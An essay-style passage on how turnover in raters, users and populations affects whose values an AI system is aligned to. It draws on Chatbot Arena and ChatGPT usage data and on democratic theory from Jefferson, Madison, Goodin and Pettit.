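Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, is one of the few places where researchers can tell raters who have changed from raters who are new. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". The mix of visitors seems to change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows that the share of requests in languages other than English varied between April 2023 and January 2025.

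Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether people had become harder to please, using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Of these votes, 17.1 percent were for "both are bad", and that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for a given pair. Harder requests explained little of the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers controlled for the language, content, difficulty and length of the requests.

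Turnover alone apparently does not explain why voters rejected both answers more often. Among the 24,508 voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month, which suggests that the same people became harsher. New voters also became harsher, and for each month later that they arrived, they were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers on their first recorded vote. Earlier research on online reviews, which Chen and colleagues discuss, instead attributes falling scores for unchanged products to changes in who writes the reviews, since early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones.

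If lenient voters leave in 2023 and harsher ones arrive in 2024, the identity that separates conversion from replacement counts the difference between them as replacement. But the newcomers need not be a different kind of person. Chen and colleagues think standards rose because people had got used to better AI, including AI they had used before visiting the site. The voters who left may have become just as harsh after leaving, in which case the total change would have been much the same without turnover.

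The evidence that individuals changed is strong but not conclusive, because the site identifies voters by network address. When an address passes from one person to another, a new voter looks like an old one who has changed their mind. Voters also judged the quality of answers, not moral values. Although people rejected both answers more often, those who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. The drift might therefore not affect a reward model trained only on comparisons, but it would affect one also trained on labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

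Developers can measure this kind of drift by asking raters to judge the same reference answers in every round. Chen and colleagues used a similar method, estimating the drift for each model from votes on pairs that did not include it, then subtracting that drift from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Subtracting the drift makes sense for finding out whether a model has got worse. But if the drift among raters matches a real change of mind in the constituency, a developer who wants to follow the constituency's values would be mistaken to subtract it.

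### Answers that no rater wrote

A rater can stay in the pool but stop contributing their own judgement by having a chatbot write the answers. Xu and Malkin looked for chatbot use in July and August 2025 with a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged people who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, people who pasted something into every open-ended question, and people who admitted using AI. On the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

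The flagged participants' answers differed significantly from everyone else's on six of nine multiple-choice questions about experience and attitudes. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private places such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict rules on data. These answers may not have come from a chatbot, however. Only 67 percent of the flagged participants passed a simple reading check, compared with 91 percent of the others, while all three chatbots the researchers tried passed. Many of the flagged participants may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

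*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data through crowdsourcing. Of the 100 who had gathered free-text answers, 44 had noticed some written by AI, and about one in seven of those 44 had left them in their data without any special treatment. The other 56 may have received none, or may have missed them.

AI-generated survey responses are probably getting harder to detect. Xu and Malkin found no participants using AI agents that operate a web browser on their own, but such agents were not yet widely available when they collected their data. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) tests agents that fill in surveys without human help, and concludes that checks designed to catch inattentive people may no longer reliably tell people from machines. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev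 and Leckie (2026) had agents imitate whole respondents with consistent personas. Existing detectors did little better than chance, though combining several traces of the agents' behaviour worked better.

All of this evidence comes from surveys and research crowdsourcing, and none of it measures how common the practice is among raters AI companies hire. However, some of the crowdsourced work is similar to what those raters do. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a paid summarising task.

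Even modest chatbot use by raters could distort measured approval. Suppose a rater pool matches its constituency at 55 percent approval of an answer, and then a fifth of the raters hand their work to a chatbot that approves of the answer 90 percent of the time. Measured approval rises to 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 90, or 62 percent, although no rater has joined, left or changed their mind. A developer should discount this 7-point rise whether the roster is fixed or rolling, because the chatbot is not a member of the constituency whose values the developer wants to measure.

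### Users as a sample of the public or as the people served

Users can influence an AI system too, through their ratings and the conversations that developers use for training. A user base can change just by growing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users a year after its launch in November 2022, almost 350 million after two years, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. These figures are for accounts, which somewhat outnumber the people using them. Even if everyone from late 2023 had stayed, about six in seven users in July 2025 would have been newcomers.

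The newcomers changed the makeup of ChatGPT's users. In the first few months after its release, about 80 percent of the weekly users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the share with typically feminine names at 37 percent in January 2024 and 52 percent in July 2025. Between May 2024 and May 2025, use grew disproportionately in countries with a GDP per person of $10,000 to $40,000. Users remained young, with those aged 18 to 25 sending about 46 percent of messages from adults who stated their age. Chatterji and colleagues report, however, that the age gaps had narrowed somewhat.

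New products and easier access also change who uses a system and what for. ChatGPT opened to people without an account in April 2024, and requests involving images and other media jumped a year later when it gained new image-generation features. People leave too, sometimes because of how the system behaves.

Even when many new users join, a population can change mainly because its existing members change. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent in June 2025, while the daily number of messages grew almost sixfold. Later users sent a higher share of non-work messages, but when Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they had signed up, they found that most of the shift happened within the groups. The share among the earliest users closely followed the overall figure. These data concern habits rather than values, but a developer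 could use the same method to find out whether a shift in users' ratings came from new users.

How a developer should respond to a changing user base depends on whom the users represent. They might be a *sample of the public*, used because asking everyone is impractical, or *the people served*, whose own values the system is meant to follow.

Suppose 60 percent of people with typically feminine names approve of an answer, and 40 percent of people with typically masculine names do. Average approval would be 47.4 percent with the user mix of January 2024 and 50.4 percent with that of July 2025. If the users are a sample of a public split evenly between the two groups, public approval was 50 percent throughout, and the 3-point rise reflects sample turnover that mostly corrected an earlier error. If the users are the people the system serves, the rise reflects constituency turnover, and approval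 in the constituency rose by 3 points.

The sample reading needs more than a balanced mix of names. OpenAI describes adoption as "resembling the general adult population", but people aged 18 to 25 make up far less than 46 percent of the world's adults. A developer who treated each message as a vote would therefore give young people far too much influence. Users can also opt out of having OpenAI train on their messages, so the users whose messages train the model may differ from users in general.

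A young user base is less of a problem if the system is meant to serve its users, because theirs are then the values that count. The developer still has to choose between counting people and counting messages, and counting messages would let heavy users outweigh everyone else. Considering only users also gives no weight to people who are affected by the system but never use it. Whether that is acceptable depends on whom the system ought to answer to, which cannot be determined from user statistics.

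## Whose population sets the target

To tell sample turnover from constituency turnover, a developer first has to decide who the constituency is. Writers on AI and on democracy have discussed six main candidates, whose memberships change at very different speeds.

| Constituency | Whom it leaves out | What counts as joining or leaving | How fast it turns over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raters | Almost everyone | Hiring, quitting, a change of contractor | Completely within weeks, if the developer switches contractors |
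| Current users | People who feel the system's effects but do not use it | Starting or stopping use | About six in seven of ChatGPT's users in July 2025 had joined since late 2023 |
| Everyone affected | Anyone whose interests the system does not touch | Coming within the system's reach, or dropping out of it | Can change with every decision |
| Citizens of a state | Foreigners, including those who live there | Birth or coming of age, death, gaining or losing citizenship | Roughly 2 percent of adults a year |
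| All living people | The dead and the unborn | Birth and death | About a quarter joined in the past 15 years |
| Living and future people | The dead | Death | Nobody joins, because the unborn already belong |

The same event can be turnover in one constituency and not in another. If a Kenyan nurse moves to Germany and starts using a chatbot at work, she joins its users at once and may become a German citizen years later. Her move does not change the population of living people.

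### Why a vote cannot settle it

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examines proposals for AI systems to act on the combined ethical views of society. He argues that designers who take this approach still have to decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them, though some like it because it seems to spare them from choosing an ethics themselves. He calls the first decision *standing*, after the legal term for the right to bring a case to court.

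Designers have to decide whose values count before any vote takes place. Baum gives the example of women in the United States, who first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. An AI system told to work out for itself who counts would still have to consult people its designers had chosen.

Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and Robert Goodin's 2007 article is one of the main works on it. Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that democracy is rule by the people, but before the people can vote on who belongs to "the people", someone must decide who may take part in that vote. Putting that decision to a vote requires another electorate, and so on without end.

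Suppose a town has 60 citizens and 40 resident foreigners, and someone proposes giving the foreigners a say in how the town's AI system behaves. If only citizens vote, the proposal fails by 35 to 25. If everyone votes and the foreigners all favour it, it passes by 65 to 35. The town may have good reasons for preferring one electorate to the other, but majority support cannot be one of them, because each electorate would choose itself.

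Who has standing also determines when turnover happens. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and that democracies routinely keep children from voting. A system that followed only people over 18 would not include a cohort until 18 years after its birth. This delay could affect, for instance, how a chatbot talks about gay and transgender people, since young people tend to be more accepting of them.

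Baum also considers leaving out violent and antisocial people, much as some democracies disenfranchise convicted felons. He worries that someone has to define who these people are, and ideas of madness and mental illness have changed dramatically over time. Under such a rule, a revised psychiatric manual could remove people from the constituency even if nobody died or moved away.

### Raters, users and citizens

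Hardly anyone argues that the raters' own values should set the target. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticize training on human comparisons for relying on a small group of paid contractors, who get their instructions from an even smaller group of the developer's employees. If the raters follow their instructions closely, a developer could replace all of them without changing the ratings much, while one new employee could change the ratings a great deal by rewriting the instructions.

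Users have a better claim, because they have to live with the system's answers. But their preferences may harm everyone else. Baum discusses self-driving cars that learn from their occupants, who may prefer to go faster even though other people breathe the pollution. In one study he cites, energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how the car was programmed. Users can also be an unusual group. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and they quickly taught it to be obscene.

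Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers having AI follow the principles of justice that a society's members endorse. This is attractive because people would live under principles they had accepted. Critics already judge some systems this way. Americans, for example, have objected that algorithms recommending parole decisions depart from the idea of fairness behind the country's criminal justice system.

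Gabriel thinks this works only up to a point. Some societies endorse oppressive practices, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to use AI there however they like. Even decent societies clash because they disagree about what is right. He also doubts that advanced AI could be divided neatly by country, since the internet kept much of its original design despite governments' efforts to localise it.

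Goodin makes a more general case against national electorates in "Proximity Principle, Adieu", a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024). He argues that territorial borders once made sense because people dealt with their neighbours more often, more deeply and on more matters than with anyone else. Distance has since become a poor guide to who affects whom. It is an especially poor guide for AI, since a company in California can change the answers people in Lagos receive the same afternoon.

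Goodin suggests that distant people could vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, rather than on everything a state does, much as federal systems already divide authority by subject. A developer could similarly follow a country's citizens on how an AI system should discuss their public holidays, and a much wider constituency on whether it should help with weapons. The developer would still have to decide which group to follow on each question.

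### Everyone affected

The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. Klingefjord and colleagues apply a version of it to AI, saying that the people a model affects should recognise and endorse the values behind it. The principle seems to solve the boundary problem by identifying the voters without a prior vote.

One flaw, as Goodin (2007) points out, is that often nobody can tell who will be affected until the decision has been made. Suppose a company is deciding whether its AI assistant should help tenants bargain for lower rents. If it helps, tenants save money and landlords lose it, but if it refuses, nobody's situation changes. If only people whose situation changes were entitled to a say, nobody would be entitled to a say in the refusal, not even the tenants who would have saved money.

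The obvious fix is to include everyone any of the options could have affected. But the money and time that go into one project could always have gone into another, so almost anyone could have been affected by almost anything. Goodin accepts this conclusion. Lagerspetz quotes him as saying that the principle would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Goodin admits this is impractical and suggests looking for the best approximation.

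Lagerspetz objects that the principle is then no longer useful. People wanted it for drawing boundaries, but in its consistent form it implies there should be none. It also gives little help in choosing an approximation, because the reasons against consulting the whole world on some matter may also be reasons against consulting a whole country. This seems right, so a developer who promises to follow "everyone affected" has not yet named a constituency.

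For a widely used AI system, counting only actual effects still leads close to Goodin's conclusion. If the advice, emails and homework that ChatGPT produced for each of its 700 million weekly users affected five other people, the users and the people affected would total about 4.2 billion. That total would include many duplicates and many trivial effects, but no developer could list the people who remained once these were removed.

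The affected group also depends partly on what the system does. Suppose delivery robots can use either of two streets at night, and their owner has promised to follow the values of the people they disturb. On the first street 30 percent of residents accept night deliveries, and on the second 70 percent do. If the software switches the robots from the first street to the second, constituency turnover raises approval by 40 percentage points without any resident moving or changing their mind.

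Goodin thinks that including too many people does no harm. He reasons that if a million people with nothing at stake vote at random alongside a thousand who have something at stake, the million votes cancel out and the thousand decide. But a million random votes will typically leave a gap of about 1,000 votes either way, so even if the thousand all agree, they will lose about one time in six. They would always win if the million stayed at home, as people with nothing at stake might.

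In practice, people often vote on matters that are none of their business. If 50.1 percent of the million are prejudiced against what the thousand want, they outvote the thousand, even if the thousand are unanimous. Lagerspetz concludes that self-government sometimes requires keeping people out. A worldwide poll on how a chatbot should discuss marriage with members of a small religious community would raise this problem.

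A rival principle is that everyone subject to a government's rules should have a say. The French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges appealed to it when she argued that women should be able to sit in the legislature because they could be executed under the law. Applied to AI, the principle favours users, since they encounter a model's refusals. But a user who dislikes the refusals can usually switch to another product, whereas the women de Gouges defended could not opt out of French law.

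### All living people

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose that systems powerful enough to affect everyone should follow the "will of humanity". They start from the belief that humanity should be able to choose its own future, and argue that any other target risks taking that choice away. For systems that affect only some people, they recommend following the will of just those people.

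They define a person's will as their considered preferences among all possible futures, insofar as these determine what the person voluntarily does. The will of humanity at time t is the set of everyone's wills at that time:

wₜ = {wₜ¹, wₜ², …, wₜᴺ}

To make this usable, Konya and colleagues imagine an enormous table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future, such as "Humans no longer eat animals". Each cell records how well a statement fits a person's will. The table can then be used to score any possible future from that person's point of view:

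score of future k for person i = Σⱼ (fit of statement j with person i's will) × (fit of statement j with future k)

They leave open how to combine different people's scores, so the proposal settles standing but not aggregation.

Such a table would separate conversion from replacement automatically. When someone changes their mind, the numbers in their row change, and when people are born, the table gains rows. Konya and colleagues call it an open question whether to delete the rows of the dead, but for now they count only people alive at time t, which makes the roster a rolling one. This fits their starting point better than a fixed roster would, because a target tied forever to the people of 2023 would let one generation choose the future for all the others.

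Nobody could ever fill in the table. Konya and colleagues calculate that if each person contributed one statement, and everyone on Earth then rated statements for a year without sleeping, at ten seconds each, they would fill 0.04 percent of the cells. At that rate, filling the table would take about 2,500 years, and everyone in the original table would have died long before it was finished. Any real version would have to rely on samples and predictions, so a change in who answers could again be mistaken for a change in humanity.

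Some values hardly depend on who is in the population. Konya and colleagues expect agreement that killing people is bad to change little from one generation to the next. If 98 percent of the people leaving a population and 97 percent of those joining it held that view, replacing half the population would move the average by half a percentage point. On a question where the two groups differed by 40 points, it would move the average by 20.

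This is a practical advantage of Gabriel's own approach, which looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept. He thinks human rights are a promising source of such principles. But broad agreement is easier to find on rights against violence than on rights to goods and services, and people who agree that AI should be "fair" often disagree about what fairness requires. Turnover is most likely to make a difference in these disputed cases.

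Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a very advanced AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Baum quotes him as saying that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and that the process should begin with the wishes of "humankind".

A later summary of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, specifies "currently existing humans". If "currently" means the day someone switches the system on, the population is fixed on a date that nobody can yet name. A child born the next day would not be counted herself, and would have to rely on what older people would have wanted for her.

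It would not matter which generation's values the AI system followed if every generation, given enough knowledge and time to think, would want the same things. Baum gives some reason to doubt that they would. The philosopher David Benatar reflected carefully on whether it is right to have children and concluded that it is wrong, a view that few people share. Baum adds that people's conclusions could depend on whether they reflect alone or in groups, and for how long.

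According to Arbital, the AI would act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agreed, which would limit the damage where generations remain divided. But Yudkowsky allowed a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity to counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. A fairly small group of newcomers with strong views could therefore change the target out of proportion to their numbers.

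### People who do not exist yet

An AI system that served only living people might still protect later generations, because living people care about their descendants. Gabriel grants this in a footnote but thinks the protection weakens as descendants become more distant. For example, if each generation gave the next one half the weight it gives itself, the fifth generation from now would get 1/32 of the present one's weight, or about 3 percent. Gabriel therefore thinks it better to say that future people count in their own right.

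Baum agrees that future generations are at risk if they have no standing of their own. He mentions the economist Stephen Marglin, who took it as axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Baum fears that an AI system built on that principle would let the living use up resources and leave the pollution to future generations. Those generations could include a vast number of people, since Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years.

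In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö disagrees with the usual view that our decisions affect people many generations from now. If he is right, the all-affected principle does not require us to include them. That would make things easier for democratic theory, but his claim may be hard to accept for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste.

Giving weight to future people's interests is different from following their values, which nobody can yet ask them about. Baum suggests that living people could act as their proxies. Lagerspetz points out that the unborn cannot authorise anyone to represent them, so a proxy may improve a decision without letting them take part in it.

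If future people greatly outnumber the living, the proxies' guesses largely determine the target. Suppose half of 100 living people support a practice, and a few proxies speak for 900 future people. If the proxies guess that 70 percent of future people will support it, overall support is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 70, or 68 percent. If they guess 40 percent, overall support is 41 percent, which is 27 points lower.

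If the constituency includes everyone who will ever live, births no longer add anyone to it. But the proxies for future people would retire or die, and if their successors guessed differently, the target would move even though the actual values of future people had not changed. This would be sample turnover, and no survey could correct it for centuries.

Gabriel has another reason for looking beyond the living. Past societies accepted serious injustices, and ours may be doing the same, so he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. Updating the target as the living population changes loosens that tie over time, but the new values may not be better.

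### Whom developers have consulted

In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues reviewed the main ways developers gave language models values. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on raters' comparisons of answers, while Anthropic had developed *constitutional AI*, in which a language model makes the comparisons using a short written list of principles. Rater turnover matters less with this method, but the principles stay the same until someone rewrites them, however much the public changes.

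*Collective constitutional AI*, a variant from 2023, let members of the public help write the list. Participants submitted statements on an online platform and voted on one another's. The organisers kept the statements with the broadest support. This gives outsiders a say, but the organisers still have to decide whom to invite.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried a different method with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed them about what mattered in answering three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named them as experts beforehand. About 89 percent of participants thought the result was fair.

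This partly succeeds in giving the most affected people more influence without having to list them first. But the organisers had already limited the electorate to Americans, even though their own standard was endorsement by everyone the model affects. We can conclude from the 89 percent figure that participants were satisfied, but not whether a Nigerian or Brazilian user would be.

Written principles for AI have had a similar bias. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which companies were the largest source and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

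None of these training methods requires a developer to say whose values the result represents, or as of what date. Suppose a developer repeats the American exercise in 2044 with 500 new people and gets different answers. If the constituency is the American public, the developer can compare cohorts and estimate how much of the change came from replacement. If the constituency is all living people, the developer has learned how one country changed but may know very little about the rest. If nobody named a constituency, nobody can tell whether the old target is outdated or the new one is wrong.

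## Whether newcomers' values count because they are members

Suppose a developer has chosen a constituency and knows that its membership, not just the sample, has turned over. The simplest argument for following the new average is that every member has an equal say over the target, and newcomers are full members. On this argument, a shift caused by their arrival has the same authority as one caused by persuasion.

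Elections already count votes on the basis of membership. A ballot from someone who came of age last year counts as much as any other. Officials do not ask older voters whether they had good reasons for changing their minds, and someone who switched parties after seeing a misleading advertisement still has one vote. If existing members need not justify a new opinion before it counts, it is hard to see why new members should have to justify theirs.

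Discounting newcomers would not keep the target where it was, either. In the 100-person example, counting only the 60 people who stayed would put the target at 63 percent, so to hold it at 50 the developer would have to keep counting the people who left. The choice is therefore between current members and former members, most of whom are dead when turnover is generational.

The comparison with elections is limited because voters know they are deciding something, and the losing side can campaign and try again. People who answer a survey or rate a chatbot usually haven't been asked to decide anything. Equal standing gives a developer a reason to weigh members' values equally, but not a reason to treat survey results as a decision by the members.

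### Jefferson's 19 years

Thomas Jefferson's letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, written in revolutionary France, is the classic argument against continuing to count the dead as members of a society. He took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take what it produces without owning it outright. Jefferson argued that a man cannot bind his land to pay his debts after his death, because he could then spend several generations' income in his own lifetime. He reasoned that a whole generation cannot do this either, because a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

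To work out how long a generation may bind itself, he first imagined people who are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die at 55. They could take on debts for 34 years at age 21, for 33 years at 22, and for only one year at 54. The next generation would then start with no debts.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson needed a different end point. He chose the date by which most of the adults alive when the debt began would have died. To calculate it, he used a table of ages at death published by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society in which the same number of people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. Half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that debts, laws and constitutions lapse after that, and that enforcing them any longer is "an act of force, and not of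 right".

People live longer now. In the European surveys, about half the adult population turned over in a little under 30 years, so the term under Jefferson's rule would be roughly that long today.

Jefferson's rule does not fit his own premises very well. He accepted that a majority can bind everyone else, which suggests that a law should last as long as the people who voted for it remain a majority. Suppose 60 percent of adults vote for a law, and supporters and opponents die at the same rate. The original supporters fall below half of the adult population once a sixth of the adults have been replaced, which would take about six years at Buffon's death rates. Only a unanimous law would last 19 years. Newcomers might support the law too, but nobody would know without asking them.

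Jefferson expected the reply that later generations are free because they can repeal any law they dislike. He answered that this would be enough only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, he wrote, the people cannot all assemble, representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them. These obstacles can keep an unpopular law in force when it has to be repealed, whereas a law with an expiry date lapses unless it is passed again. An AI system in use is more like the law that has to be repealed, since it keeps applying the old values until someone changes it.

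### Madison's reply

Madison replied on 4 February 1790. He called the idea a great one, then tested it separately on constitutions, on laws that make irrevocable commitments such as debts, and on ordinary laws.

Madison had the stronger argument about debts. He wrote that the living are entitled to the earth only in its natural state, and that the improvements made by the dead come with obligations. A debt taken on to repel an invader benefits later generations as well as the one that incurs it, and Madison thought the debt the United States then owed might be mainly for the benefit of posterity. His test was whether the debts the dead left to the living were greater than the benefits they left.

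Madison's test works better than a fixed term, as one of Jefferson's own examples shows. Jefferson imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoese moneylenders and spending everything on food and drink. The borrowers would pay no interest for 19 years, and their successors would then pay more than 12 percent a year for ever. Under Madison's test, the successors would owe nothing, because they got nothing from the loan. But they would still have to repay a 40-year loan for a harbour that they use. Jefferson's rule would cancel whatever remained of either loan after 19 years.

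Madison's objections to expiring constitutions and laws were mostly practical. He argued that a government that had to be renewed so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might be left with no government at all. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and people would fight over what replaced them. These are good reasons not to let everything expire at once, but they don't justify stopping newcomers from changing the law whenever they have the votes.

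Madison thought that a majority could bind a minority only because everyone had first accepted majority rule. People born later have never said they accept it. If their silence cannot count as acceptance, he argued, every law would need unanimous approval again whenever new members arrived. Jefferson also needs some form of tacit consent, because a woman who turned 21 the year after a law passed would be bound for 18 years by a vote in which she had no part.

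But silence is good evidence of consent only if objecting is easy and might achieve something. Jefferson's list of obstacles to repeal suggests that objecting often would not achieve anything. Madison conceded that the doctrine of tacit consent could be dangerous, though he thought good government could contain the danger. Silence is even weaker evidence in the case of AI, because someone who has no idea how a chatbot got its values has not accepted them by continuing to use it.

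### The modern debate over generational sovereignty

In *Sovereignty Across Generations* (2023), the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara contrasts two views of a people and its constitution. On the *serial* view, which he traces to Jefferson among others, each generation owns the constitution outright and may change it however it likes. On the *sequential* view, which Ferrara defends, the people includes past, present and future generations. Living voters are only one part of it, so they may amend the constitution but must keep its core commitments. In *Intergenerational Reciprocity and Sequential Democratic Sovereignty* (2025), Ferrara bases this limit on "vertical reciprocity", the requirement that all generations, as free and equal, could accept the terms.

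Ferrara worries that, on the serial view, six generations in a row could each overturn their country's basic institutions and nobody could call this illegitimate. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, accepts this implication but denies that it is a flaw. Such a country would waste money on transitions and scare off investors. These are good reasons against constant change, but each generation would still have the right to make its own changes. Keeping a bad constitution for six generations could be just as harmful. Gosseries adds that written constitutions last less than 20 years on average, so countries have come close to Jefferson's term without adopting his rule.

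Gosseries gives two arguments for the serial view. One is that the *last word* prevails. A court that has changed its mind is not bound by what it said a year ago, just as a patient's latest instructions replace her earlier ones. The other is that the *living word* prevails. People should have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects them, and decisions made now cannot significantly affect the dead.

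The last word is a reason for a target to move when members change their minds (conversion), and the living word is a reason for it to move when the members themselves change (replacement). Conversion and replacement may therefore have equal authority for different reasons, and someone could accept one reason without the other. Gosseries notes that the philosopher Bengtson takes the opposite view on the dead, and that Mulgan has described a voting scheme that would represent the dead.

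However, the living-word argument does not quite support *equal* standing. If people should have power in proportion to how much a policy affects them, a 20-year-old who will live with it for 60 years should have more say than an 80-year-old, and young newcomers would count for more than older members. The principle of one person, one vote needs another basis, such as the idea that unequal votes treat some members as inferior.

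Pellegrino (2025) objects in *Sovereignty Across Generations: A Restatement* that the sequential view privileges the founders. The founders could write a constitution without deferring to anyone before them, while every later generation has to respect what they wrote. A later generation can depart from the founders' project only if the generations after it accept the change, so it cannot know at the time whether it is acting legitimately. John Rawls had answered a similar complaint by saying that citizens are fully autonomous if they live under a just constitution that they understand and endorse. That answer may satisfy newcomers who endorse the constitution they inherit, but it barely addresses those who reject it.

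A fixed roster gives the same privilege to whoever belonged to the constituency on the chosen date. That date is harder to defend than the date of a constitutional founding, because it may be just the month when the developer ran a survey.

Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that the dead can rule the living through intermediaries, even though they cannot enforce anything themselves. On their account, the dead subject the living to their will if they meant to guide later generations, and present officials treat the inherited rules as reasons for action and have the power to enforce them. A developer who kept applying the values of a fixed roster because its members had asked for this would play much the same role as those officials.

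### Groups that outlast their members

A court or church can remain the same institution even after all its members are replaced. If a society is like this, newcomers join something that already has its own commitments.

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) argues in *Five elements of group agency* that, to have a mind in this sense, a group needs shared goals it can pursue in varied circumstances, members who go along with its decisions, and a recognised way of speaking for the whole group. It must also be able to revise its attitudes even as its members change. People on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child do not qualify, because they have no settled way of deciding what to do next.

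A majority vote on each issue is not enough either. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit gives the example of a political party that votes on taxes in March, defence in June and other spending in September.

| Member | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| B | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
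| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member's budget could balance, but the party has promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond examples like this one, and that no systematic mechanism solves such aggregation problems in general.

One of Pettit's remedies is for members to treat each vote as provisional. They check it against the group's earlier commitments and, if they find a conflict, discuss which commitment to give up. Newcomers can take part on equal terms and can overturn any earlier decision, but they have to take those decisions into account.

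A survey average involves none of this. Respondents do not check this year's answers against last year's commitments, nobody has authority to speak for them, and they cannot make a promise together. Pettit gives people who live in the same postal area as an example of an unorganised collection, and a chatbot's users are not much more organised. So when average support among such people rises from 50 to 70 percent, no group has changed its mind, because no group had taken a position. A developer who bases a set of principles on separate majority votes may also repeat the party's mistake and end up with a set that no consistent system could follow.

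Pettit does count states as group agents. A country's laws and treaties can therefore remain its commitments after everyone who voted for them has died. But a group's commitments can be a poor guide to what its members value. In another of his examples, three co-owners of a firm consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Two think the danger is serious, two think the equipment would work, and two think they could afford it. Each rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase. If they vote on each claim separately, all the claims pass and the firm buys equipment that none of its owners wants.

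Members may also go along with a group unwillingly, as in Pettit's example of workers who join a company because they would otherwise starve. A state's continuity is therefore a reason to respect its commitments until it revises them, but not to assume that its people share them. Humanity has no comparable way of forming and revising commitments, so a developer who chooses all living people as the constituency cannot appeal to a continuing body.

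### When someone alters the electorate on purpose

Suppose a village has 100 voters, of whom 55 oppose a new mine and 45 support it. Just before the vote, the mining company moves in 30 of its workers, who all support the mine. The mine wins 75 to 55. If membership is all that matters, the company has won fairly, and anyone who controls who becomes a member can decide which values prevail.

The company did something wrong, but this does not mean the workers' votes should count for less. Jefferson's remark about fairly obtaining the majority's will suggests changing how the vote is held. The villagers could postpone it or require the same period of residence for everyone. Once the workers have lived there for years, though, discounting their votes would punish them for what their employer did. Children are an even clearer case. The large conservative families that Vogl and Freese studied shift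 public opinion, but hardly anyone thinks a third child deserves a smaller vote, even if the parents had hoped to swing an election.

Suppose instead that the company brings nobody in but forces 20 opponents out of their homes, and the mine wins by 45 to 35. Everyone who voted was entitled to vote, and the 20 people who had to leave were too. A fixed roster dated before the evictions would include them, but a rolling roster would not. The equal-standing argument therefore works only if the membership itself is legitimate, and it provides no way to test that, which is the boundary problem again.

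### A minority that newcomers would stop protecting

In a country that has long protected a small religious group's freedom to worship, turnover might produce a majority that wants to ban the religion. An AI system that followed the new majority might start helping officials find secret congregations.

The ban would be no better if the old majority had been persuaded to support it. The problem is what majorities may do, however their members came to hold their views. A majority that claims the right to decide because every member counts equally cannot use that right to make some members count for less. This limit protects freedom of worship, speech and the vote, but not everything a minority might value. For example, newcomers may outvote a group that wants public money for its schools.

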